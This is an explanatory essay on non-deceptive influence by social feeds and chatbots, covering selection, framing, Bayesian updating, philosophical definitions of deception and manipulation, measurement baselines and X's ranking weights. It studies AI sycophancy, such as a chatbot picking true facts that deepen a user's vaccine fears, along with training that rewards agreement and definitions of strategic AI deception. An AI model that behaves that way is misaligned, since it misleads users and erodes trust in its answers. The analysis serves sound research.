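# How AI systems shape beliefs without deception: selection, framing and reinforcement

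## How feeds and chatbots decide what a user sees, and how beliefs change

AI systems can change what people believe without telling them anything false. A social media feed can do this through the posts it puts at the top, and a chatbot through the facts it mentions and the tone of its answers. Here, "non-deceptive influence" means a change in belief caused by a system that states nothing false and does not aim to make the user believe something false.

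For example, a user might tell a chatbot that she has doubts about the flu shot. Two true stories in that day's news are relevant. A new study found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child had a severe allergic reaction after this year's shot. The chatbot tells her only about the child. She returns the next day slightly more worried and says so, and the chatbot gives her another true story that fits her worry. If this continues for long enough, she may cancel her appointment, even though nobody has lied to her.

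The example comes from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of such conversations. A chatbot of this kind, which the paper calls a factual sycophant, states only truths but picks the ones that support what the user has just said. This rule doesn't favor any view of vaccines. If she had written that she was inclined to trust the shot, the same rule would have led the chatbot to show her the study.

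This kind of influence takes three forms. Selection determines which items or facts a user sees, and in what order. Framing changes the wording, emphasis or starting point but not the underlying facts. For example, a leaflet can report side effects as the share of patients harmed or the share unharmed. Reinforcement raises a user's confidence in a belief she already holds, through agreement, praise or repetition. The flu-shot conversation combines selection with reinforcement, and real systems often mix all three.

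### How many people use these systems

About 5.81 billion social media accounts were active in October 2026, equal to 69.9% of the world's population, and the average internet user spent 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social and video platforms. These figures come from the Digital 2027 report by the marketing agency We Are Social and the media-monitoring company Meltwater, as MarketingNews reported in *La inteligencia artificial ya llega al 39% de la población mundial* (2026). We Are Social warns that the number of accounts is not the number of people. It is probably higher, since it equals more than nine in ten of the 6.3 billion people that the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates are online. Still, Instagram and Facebook, among the largest platforms, each have more than 3 billion users, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta still has the widest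 social media reach*.

Chatbots are catching up quickly. The same Digital 2027 report estimates that 3.24 billion people, or 38.9% of the world's population, use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request) each month, up 57% in a year. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That number may be too high, since one person with two accounts or devices can count twice. *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, from Radar Digital, traces this problem to OpenAI's own study of its audience. But online adults are still 74% more likely to use a search engine than an AI platform to research a product or company, according to MarketingNews.

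### How a recommender system fills a feed

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. There is far too much material for anyone to look through, so a fast first pass selects perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows, posts that similar users liked and posts that are popular that day. A slower statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end, reply or share. The system combines these estimates into a score for each candidate and sorts the candidates by score. Further rules remove duplicates and prohibited material, and make room for advertisements.

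The system uses what the user does next to update its estimates of how she will respond to other items. If she lingers over a post about vaccine injuries, the estimates for similar posts go up, even if she neither agreed with the post nor enjoyed it. An item's accuracy affects the calculation only if the company has added a separate signal for it.

Search engines also rank existing pages, but they start from the user's words, which can reflect a belief the user already holds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an example from Leung and Urminsky in which people search for the health risks of caffeine instead of its health effects. The engine returns pages on risks, as it should, and the searcher sees a one-sided sample. People do not notice that their queries are one-sided and do not correct for it.

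### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that developers first train to predict text. Given a passage with the continuation hidden, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but plausibility is a weak standard. A question about the flu shot might continue as a medical leaflet or as a quarrel on a forum, and a model with only this training could produce either.

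Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from this stage. Two parts of post-training affect what the model tells users.

One is training on human feedback. People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high predicted ratings. This adjustment is called reinforcement learning because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. (It is unrelated to reinforcement in the sense above, which happens to a user's belief.) People often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so this step can also teach a model sycophancy, a tendency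 to side with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants.

Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. Developers can have a model judge or rewrite draft answers against such a document, then train on the results. This way, a general instruction, such as to be honest, shapes many answers that no human rater has seen. Principles and ratings can conflict, so a written instruction to be candid does not by itself determine what the model does when a user would plainly rather hear something else.

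Along with the user's question, the model usually receives the conversation so far and instructions from the company that runs the service. Sometimes it also receives stored notes about the user or web pages that a search has just found. It composes the answer piece by piece from all of this, including her doubt about the flu shot.

### Choosing from a stock and composing on demand

The main difference between feeds and chatbots is that a feed selects from material that already exists, whereas a chatbot composes an answer for this user at this moment. Batista and Griffiths regard this as a difference in kind, and there are practical reasons to think they are right. If a user has a suspicion that nobody has ever written about, a feed has little to show them, and the suspicion may fade because they find nobody who shares it. A chatbot can immediately write three pages about it in the user's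 own vocabulary.

A chatbot's influence is also harder to measure than a feed's because the chatbot composes its answers. Measuring bias requires a baseline, a neutral selection or wording to compare against. For a feed, the obvious baseline is the same posts in chronological order, although this favours whoever posts most often. A chatbot's answer has no fixed set of items to reorder, so researchers have to construct a baseline. Chandra and colleagues use an imaginary impartial chatbot that picks a relevant fact at random and reports it truthfully.

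The distinction between feeds that select content and chatbots that write it is less clear in practice. A chatbot that searches the web before answering selects sources as well as writing sentences, and feeds now include many posts that AI systems wrote.

### Bayesian updating

To judge whether a system has moved someone's belief too far, one needs an account of how far the evidence should have moved it. The standard account is Bayesian updating: a person revises the probability of a claim in proportion to how well the claim predicts the new evidence. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%. The rule is then a single multiplication:

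odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly a person believes the claim.

Suppose the user has no idea whether the flu shot is dangerous, so her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a news item about the shot has a 60% chance of being alarming if the shot is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe, and is otherwise reassuring. Chandra and colleagues chose likelihoods of this size for their simulations. The likelihood ratio of an alarming item is 60/40, or 1.5. One such item moves her odds to 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability that the shot is dangerous. A second moves them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Twelve in a row would bring them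 to about 130 to 1, above the 99% confidence that Chandra and colleagues use as the threshold at which someone might act on a false belief.

A reassuring item multiplies the odds of danger by 40/60, which cancels exactly one alarming item, so weak and contradictory evidence can still lead to the truth. If the shot is safe and she reads a hundred items that reach her at random, about sixty will be reassuring and forty alarming. The surplus of twenty raises the odds that the shot is safe to more than 3,000 to 1.

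Now suppose the chatbot looks at two items each day and passes on an alarming one whenever it can. Even if the vaccine is safe, at least one of the two will be alarming on 64% of days, because the chance that both are reassuring is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If she keeps voicing her doubt and treats each item as a random draw, over a hundred days she will see about 64 alarming items and 36 reassuring ones, and she will become confident that the vaccine is unsafe. Every item was true, and her multiplication was correct given her assumption that the items were drawn at random.

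The assumption was wrong. A user who knew the chatbot's rule would reason that an alarming item appears on 84% of days if the shot is dangerous and on 64% if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of only 1.31. She would also treat a reassuring item as unusually strong evidence of safety, since the chatbot shows one only when it has nothing alarming to report. Batista and Griffiths similarly argue that even a perfectly rational reasoner, free of confirmation bias and wishful thinking, is misled if she believes that examples come from the world at large when they come from a sample built around her own hypothesis.

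People do not calculate likelihood ratios in their heads. The Bayesian reasoner is a benchmark, and Chandra and colleagues also treat it as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, because someone who distrusts chatbots and barely updates on what they say would be harder to sway than the model's ideal reasoner. That person would also learn less from a good chatbot.

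### What experiments measure

When researchers report that a system changed beliefs, they may mean any of several things, and the results need not agree.

Researchers most commonly measure belief change by asking participants to rate a claim on a scale, such as 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using a system, then comparing the average shift with that of a control group. If one person moves from 40 to 20 and another from 60 to 80, the average stays the same even though both now hold stronger views. Measuring extremity, the distance from the midpoint of the scale, reveals this change, which is 20 points for each person. Equal steps on a probability scale also do not represent equal amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 51% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% takes one of about 2.

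A person can be very sure of a moderate opinion or unsure of an extreme one, so many studies ask participants how certain they are as well as what they think. Batista and Griffiths summarise experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which found that participants' views were both more extreme and more certain after brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots.

None of these measures shows whether a belief became more accurate. Testing that requires a question with a known answer, so some researchers use puzzles. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover the hidden rule behind number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying new sequences. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers could then check whether confidence had risen from the first round to the last and whether the final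 guess was correct.

Although the experiment is well controlled, its confidence ratings can still be misread. Participants could change their guess between rounds, so a higher rating may reflect stronger belief in the same guess or a justified preference for a better one. Also, 16.1% of participants who received random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot kept confirming their guesses. If discouraged participants were more likely to leave, the remaining ratings would make the random group look more confident than it was.

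Behaviour is the hardest outcome to measure and usually the one people care about most. Many experiments settle for stated intentions. For instance, Cheng and colleagues, whose work Batista and Griffiths also summarise, found that sycophantic AI made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person, but stated willingness may not match what participants would have done. Companies hold vast records of what users do, but these mostly concern engagement, meaning measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Engagement may not predict other behaviour, since a user who reads every post about vaccine injuries may still get vaccinated.

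## Where influence stops and deception or manipulation begins

In the flu-shot example, a woman came to believe something false by reading true stories that a chatbot chose for her. Some people would call that deception, and others would reply that nobody can deceive with the truth. Deciding between these views requires definitions of deception and several related terms.

### Lying, paltering and bullshit

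*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. A statement can meet all four conditions even if nobody believes it, or if it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is staying with cousins. By coincidence the comrade is in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied while saying something true.

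People can mislead without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. John will probably conclude that she hasn't seen him, because he assumes she is trying to answer his question. Philosophers call this conclusion an implicature because Mary conveys it without stating it. They use the term paltering for making a true statement in order to convey something false. A half-truth does this by leaving something out, as when a seller mentions a car's new engine but not its failing brakes.

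Some philosophers would say Mary lied, because they count any statement intended to deceive as a lie. The traditional definition is narrower, but her answer is no more honest under it.

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. A job applicant who praises a firm's values without considering whether the firm holds them is bullshitting. The applicant is only saying what will please the interviewer, and some of it may turn out to be true.

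### Deception

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success, so a person whose false answer isn't believed has only tried to deceive. Deceiving also doesn't require a statement. A homeowner can deceive a thief into thinking the house is about to be empty by packing a suitcase where the thief can see.

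Philosophers have proposed several changes to this definition, some of which matter for AI. Thomas Carson argues that the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her. Carson and others also hold that a person can deceive someone by causing them to keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up.

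Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go much further, counting it as deception to prevent someone from learning a truth or to let someone go on believing a falsehood. They do not require any intention. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, is unconvinced. If someone hides a page of the newspaper so that a reader never hears of a distant earthquake, the reader is ignorant of it but has no false belief about it.

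### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion changes a person's mind by giving her reasons she can assess for herself. Coercion leaves her with only one acceptable option. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both, but don't agree on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

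In an especially influential account of how manipulation bypasses reason, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. The target does not know how the influence works and could not easily find out. This seems to fit feeds, since few users know why a particular post reached the top. Researchers still use the idea, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her. But most people would also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are hard to miss.

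On the trickery account, manipulating someone means getting them into a faulty state of mind. That state can be a false belief, so deception counts as one kind of manipulation, but it can also be an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. The account could apply to a feed that leaves a user with accurate beliefs about vaccine injuries if she thinks about them all day because of it. It does not cover nagging, which involves no trick. The pressure account does, but it leaves out trickery, so some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Shlomo Cohen, among others, doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it.

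Not every appeal to something other than reason is manipulative. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may be a fair way to discourage someone from smoking, even if they learn nothing new from it.

### Can a system deceive by saying only true things?

The argument that a truthful system cannot deceive goes as follows:

1. A system deceives a user only if it intentionally causes her to believe something false.
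2. It can do that only by stating something false.
3. The system states nothing false.
4. Therefore, the system does not deceive her.

The reasoning is valid, but Mary's answer to John shows that intentional deception does not require a false statement. One can repair the argument by replacing the claims about statements with a claim about aims:

1. A system deceives a user only if it intentionally causes her to believe something false.
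2. The system has no aim of making her believe something false.
3. Therefore, the system does not deceive her.

Truthfulness plays no part in the repaired argument. A company that shows that every sentence its chatbot produces is accurate has done something valuable, but it has not ruled out deception. To do that, it would have to show something about what the chatbot aims at and defend the assumption that deception requires an aim.

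### Five hard cases

Suppose a doctor recommends a drug and lists only its benefits. Patients expect doctors to mention serious risks, so leaving them out implies there are none. If the doctor knows of a serious risk and wants the patient to think there is none, he is deceiving her with a half-truth. If he has simply forgotten the risk, he is not deceiving her under the traditional definition, though he may still be negligent. The philosopher Joseph Ellin takes a stricter view. In the excerpts in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion, and he allows that deception can be inadvertent. A patient who never considers side effects is a harder case, because she may have no false belief about them.

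Ranking posts in a feed asserts nothing about them, so it can't be a lie, but it can still deceive, just as the homeowner with the suitcase deceived without asserting anything. An operator would be deceiving depositors through ranking alone if he moved reports of a bank's troubles to the bottom of a feed so that they would think the bank was sound. Most ranking software instead puts a post first because it predicts that the user will click, regardless of whether the post would leave her better or worse informed. A label on such a feed can still be false, as when a company calls a list "most read" but orders it by advertising revenue.

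A man who tells a friend that her mediocre novel is brilliant, and believes it, is not lying or trying to deceive her. As Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, the usual dictionary definitions of sycophancy involve insincere praise in pursuit of self-interest, so he isn't a sycophant by those definitions either. AI researchers still disagree about which behaviours the word covers, but they have largely dropped motive from its meaning because they can rarely observe it. That seems sensible, because if the man would have praised almost anything his friend wrote, she can learn very little about the book from his praise, however sincere it is.

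In the fourth case, the user asks for one side. A student preparing for a debate asks a chatbot for the strongest case against zoos. She knows that the answer is partial and why, so there is no deception. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also exclude transparent persuasion, along with ordinary mistakes. The answer may still change her mind more than it should, since she can know that a case is one-sided without knowing what the other side would say. And if she posts the text without explaining where it came from, her readers may take it for a balanced account. A leading question is also easy to mistake for a request for one side. Someone who asks why zoos are cruel may want a one-sided case, or may have phrased an open question badly.

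The factual sycophant is the hardest of the five. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, its choice of truths can still lead to a delusional spiral, in which a user grows more confident in a false belief over a long exchange. But the chatbot does not specifically aim to promote falsehoods. If the flu shot really were dangerous, the chatbot would follow the same rule with a worried user and would strengthen a true belief.

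On the traditional definition, the factual sycophant does not deceive, because it does not believe that the user's view is false. But Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. The factual sycophant resembles Michael, who vouched for the bridge without knowing anything about it. If it makes sense to say that the chatbot intends to strengthen the user's belief, then on Carson's definition it deceives her whenever that belief is false. The factual sycophant also resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter, except that its rule guarantees that each statement is true but disregards whether the conclusion they support is true.

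### Definitions of AI deception that require intent

It is not obvious what it would mean for a chatbot to intend anything. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed an answer in 2023 that relies only on behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it in three conditions. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not believe the claim.

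In this framework, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that it would be willing to choose something else if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can hold its position or retreat. The attacker sees this move and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for holding when strong or retreating when weak.

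In equilibrium, the attacker attacks only defenders who retreat. A weak defender who retreats gets 1 point, and one who holds gets 2, so weak defenders hold. The attacker then acts as though the defender were strong, even though it is weak. To test for intention, suppose the attacker was never going to attack. A weak defender would now earn 3 points by retreating and only 2 by holding, so it would retreat. This shows that it held to prevent the attack. All three conditions hold, so the weak defender has deceived the attacker without stating anything.

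This definition requires intent, but it may still cover sycophancy. Suppose that a chatbot has learned to agree with users because agreement earns high ratings. If users had given high ratings regardless, training would not have favoured agreement, so the agreement seems to be a means of influencing the user's decision about the rating. Now suppose that a user falsely believes that the flu shot is dangerous, and the chatbot agrees with her. If it would give her the same answer whether or not the shot was dangerous, then by the behavioural test it does not believe that the shot is dangerous. The three conditions therefore seem to hold, and as stated they do not even require the chatbot to have caused the false belief.

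One could reply that training adjusted the model to ratings, and that the finished model may only be repeating learned behavior, without adapting its answers to obtain anything from this user. Whether that counts as intent depends on whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with its training process.

### Definitions that look only at effects

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception without reference to intent, as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients. Their example is a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce something plausible, it may have learned in training to agree with hopeful users, or it may have an objective that the user's belief would serve, such as keeping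 her engaged. Under their definition, the claim is deceptive in all three cases. They call deception "strategic" only when it serves an objective and "behavioral" when it is a side effect of training, and they classify most current sycophancy as behavioral.

True statements can also be deceptive. Shi and colleagues use the term "pragmatic distortion" for technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. A sycophantic AI system that states only facts would therefore deceive users if it reliably left them with false beliefs.

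Shi and colleagues say they take their definition from an earlier survey, *AI Deception* (2023). But the survey also requires that the system cause false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and it acknowledges that sycophancy is a less clear-cut case than strategic deception. Without that requirement, the definition is very broad. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too low systematically induces false beliefs, but nobody would say that it deceives. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) uses the word even more broadly, applying "banal deception" to subtle influence through default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation. If all of this is deception, the word no longer distinguishes what the weak defender did.

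The case for judging AI systems by their effects is that users are harmed by being misled whatever the cause, and the cause is hard to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of open models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour looked deceptive but arose without a deceptive mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is direct evidence of such a mechanism.

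But effects are hard to observe too. Ye and colleagues object that most studies of sycophancy measure what models say rather than what users come to believe, so calling sycophancy deception assumes an effect on users' beliefs that few of these studies have checked. The definition also applies only when there is a fact the user can be wrong about. Someone who asks whether her sister was rude may come away much more certain of her opinion, and it may be impossible to say that the opinion is false.

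Distinguishing intent from effect is useful in practice because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the remedies differ. Changing the training signal may stop a system from habitually agreeing with users. But a system that misleads people in pursuit of an objective could look for another way to mislead them, so developers would have to constrain the objective itself. Existing tests help little with statements that are true but misleading, whether or not the system intends to mislead. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues reviewed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion.

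### Four criteria for manipulation

Intent complicates definitions of manipulation in a similar way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. We can apply them to a feed that shows a worried user more and more posts about vaccine injuries.

A system has an incentive to influence a user if doing so would increase its reward in training. To look for one, researchers draw a diagram of what affects what and check whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. Suppose worried users click more. If the reward is the total number of clicks over several months, such a path exists, because making a user more worried today brings in clicks later. If the reward is only the next click, the system gains nothing from the user's future worry. An incentive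 isn't sufficient for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating text from the internet.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, as when a feed that tries out posts at random happens to alarm someone. But researchers disagree on how to measure intent. Software that predicts only the next click doesn't plan around the user's beliefs, but if a company keeps retraining and adjusting it for profit, it may produce much the same feed as software that does.

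Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she does not. The claim about coercion seems wrong, because a user who recognises an app's "we miss you" notification as a guilt trip and resents it is still free to ignore it. It is also unclear what a user must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. She may know that software chooses her posts but not that it favours clicks, or what it has inferred about her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

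Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Harm may not be essential to manipulation. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations because people tend not to change defaults, and one could call that manipulation with a good result. People also disagree about which changes in belief are harmful, especially in politics.

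Leaving out a criterion also causes problems. If a definition doesn't require intent, a single accident can count as manipulation. Some definitions that don't require harm would include a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, even though the program is meant to change what students believe and they may have asked for that.

The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the topic, avoids the question of intent. On his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for what it gets the person to think or do. A feed that selects for clicks fits this description, and so does a factual sycophant. A chronological feed also orders posts without regard to whether they reveal reasons, but it does not choose them for their effect on the reader, and that seems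 to be the relevant difference.

### The baseline problem

Anyone who claims that a feed or a chatbot pushed someone too far has to say what it should have shown instead, because some selection and framing is unavoidable. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and even if she gives both figures, she has to give one of them first.

The lack of a neutral frame does not excuse every choice of frame, although some people conclude from it that deliberate framing is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Without a neutral option, any measurement of bias also depends on which of many possible baselines is used.

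One possible baseline for judging bias is the user's own earlier beliefs, so that any significant change counts as bias. This doesn't work, because a good news service changes beliefs every day. Another is what the user would have believed without the system, but she would have read or watched something else, which might have misled her more. For feeds, Carroll and colleagues mention random recommendations and a competitor's system as alternatives to chronological order. Random posts would mostly bore the user, and a competitor's system may have the same bias.

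Giving both sides equal time is less fair than it sounds when most of the evidence points one way, because it hides that imbalance. In the flu-shot example, where the shot is safe, an undecided reader would become confident of its safety after reading a hundred random items but would stay undecided after reading fifty alarming and fifty reassuring ones. The measured bias also depends on the baseline. The sycophantic chatbot showed alarming items 64% of the time, which is 24 percentage points above the 40% in a random sample but only 14 above the 50% under equal time.

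A random sample of relevant evidence, the baseline that Chandra and colleagues use, is therefore better for factual questions. Someone still has to decide what is relevant and where to sample from. If newspapers report allergic reactions and ignore injections that cause no reaction, a random sample of their stories will also make injections seem more dangerous than they are.

Ye and colleagues describe two more baselines for chatbots. Atwell and colleagues measure how far a model moves towards a user's stated view compared with a Bayesian reasoner who has seen the same evidence. This works even when nobody knows the right answer, but the researchers must choose the reasoner's starting beliefs and how strongly each piece of evidence counts. Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots with people recruited online. This shows whether a chatbot affirms users more than people do, but people also flatter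 each other.

A researcher can also ask a chatbot the same question twice, once as a user who fears the flu shot and once as a user who trusts it, and compare the facts in the answers. This detects selection that depends on the user's opinion, and it doesn't require a neutral answer as a reference. But some differences are appropriate, since a frightened user may need her particular fear addressed. The comparison also can't detect alarmism that is the same for every user.

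Carroll and colleagues suggest asking feed users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This respects users' own values, but someone who has become wrongly convinced that vaccines are dangerous may well approve of that change, so her approval cannot show that the belief is accurate.

No single baseline works for every purpose. Randomly sampled evidence or a Bayesian reasoner suits questions about accuracy. Comparing the answers a system gives to different users suits questions about sycophancy, and comparing a particular feed with its chronological order can show what the ranking algorithm adds. A result is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which baseline they used.

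### The working definition and its disputed cases

Non-deceptive influence still means influence that involves neither false statements nor the aim of causing a false belief. From here on, though, a system counts as having that aim only if the belief's falsity helps explain what the system does. The weak defender has this aim because it needs the attacker to be wrong, but a factual sycophant does not, because it would support the user's view just as readily if the view were true. Non-deceptive influence in this sense may or may not be manipulative, and it includes good explanations as well as one-sided ones.

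The factual sycophant remains the main disputed case. It deceives under Carson's definition if it has intentions, and under Shi and colleagues' definition if its users reliably end up with false beliefs. Silence that leaves a user ignorant but not mistaken is also disputed.

The hardest disputes may concern companies. Suppose a company learns from its own research that its feed leaves many users with a false belief about vaccines, but changes nothing because the feed is profitable. The finding doesn't give the software an aim, but the company is now knowingly letting people go on believing something false. Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception, though it falls outside Mahon's narrower definition.

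## Selection in social media feeds and search results

Most users see only a small part of what a feed or search engine could show them, so the order of items largely determines what they read.

### How a feed scores posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). To turn its predictions of what a user will do with a post into a score, X's software multiplies the probability of each action by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

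score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a reply × weight of a reply) + …

X published the weights it uses to rank posts in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for reporting the post.

Suppose the software has to rank two posts about the flu shot. One calmly explains who should get it, and the other calls everyone who gets it a sheep. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the last column uses X's weights.

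| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both weights are 0.5 | Score with X's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.275 |

If a reply counted the same as a like, the calm post would rank first. Because a reply counts ten times as much, the angry post ranks well ahead, and it would rank first at any ratio above 1.25. The user may reply only to say that the angry post is wrong, but the formula adds the same amount for an objection as for praise.

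The high weight for replies may be meant to offset their rarity rather than to favour arguments. People reply much less often than they like, so with equal weights, replies would hardly affect the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August release, reports that this reason appears in the code. Rarity also explains the enormous weight for reports. That weight multiplies the chance that this particular user will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so the users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If she had a 0.01% chance of reporting the angry post, its score would fall by only 0.023. It would rank below the calm post only if that chance rose above about 0.075%.

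Some evidence suggests that real feeds favour posts that users object to. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research which found that X's feed prioritised posts at odds with users' stated values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. The study covered 715 American users, and the effect was stronger among Democrats, according to *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026). *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with reverse-chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

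X has since changed its formula. Bonk (2026) reports in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* that X's former head of product said the reply prediction had contributed more to "ragebait" than anything else. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and X was labelling posts that push people to reply. A labelled post is supposed to earn no points for replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was live. The labelling may also miss posts that make people angry enough to reply without asking them to.

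Even a complete list of weights would not reveal which posts spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the probabilities being weighted come from models trained on private data, and that users and software keep reacting to each other. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how a feed affects people's opinions.

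### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

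Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants (roughly 3,760 people) had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest (roughly 1,200) had been using the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers could compare people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had.

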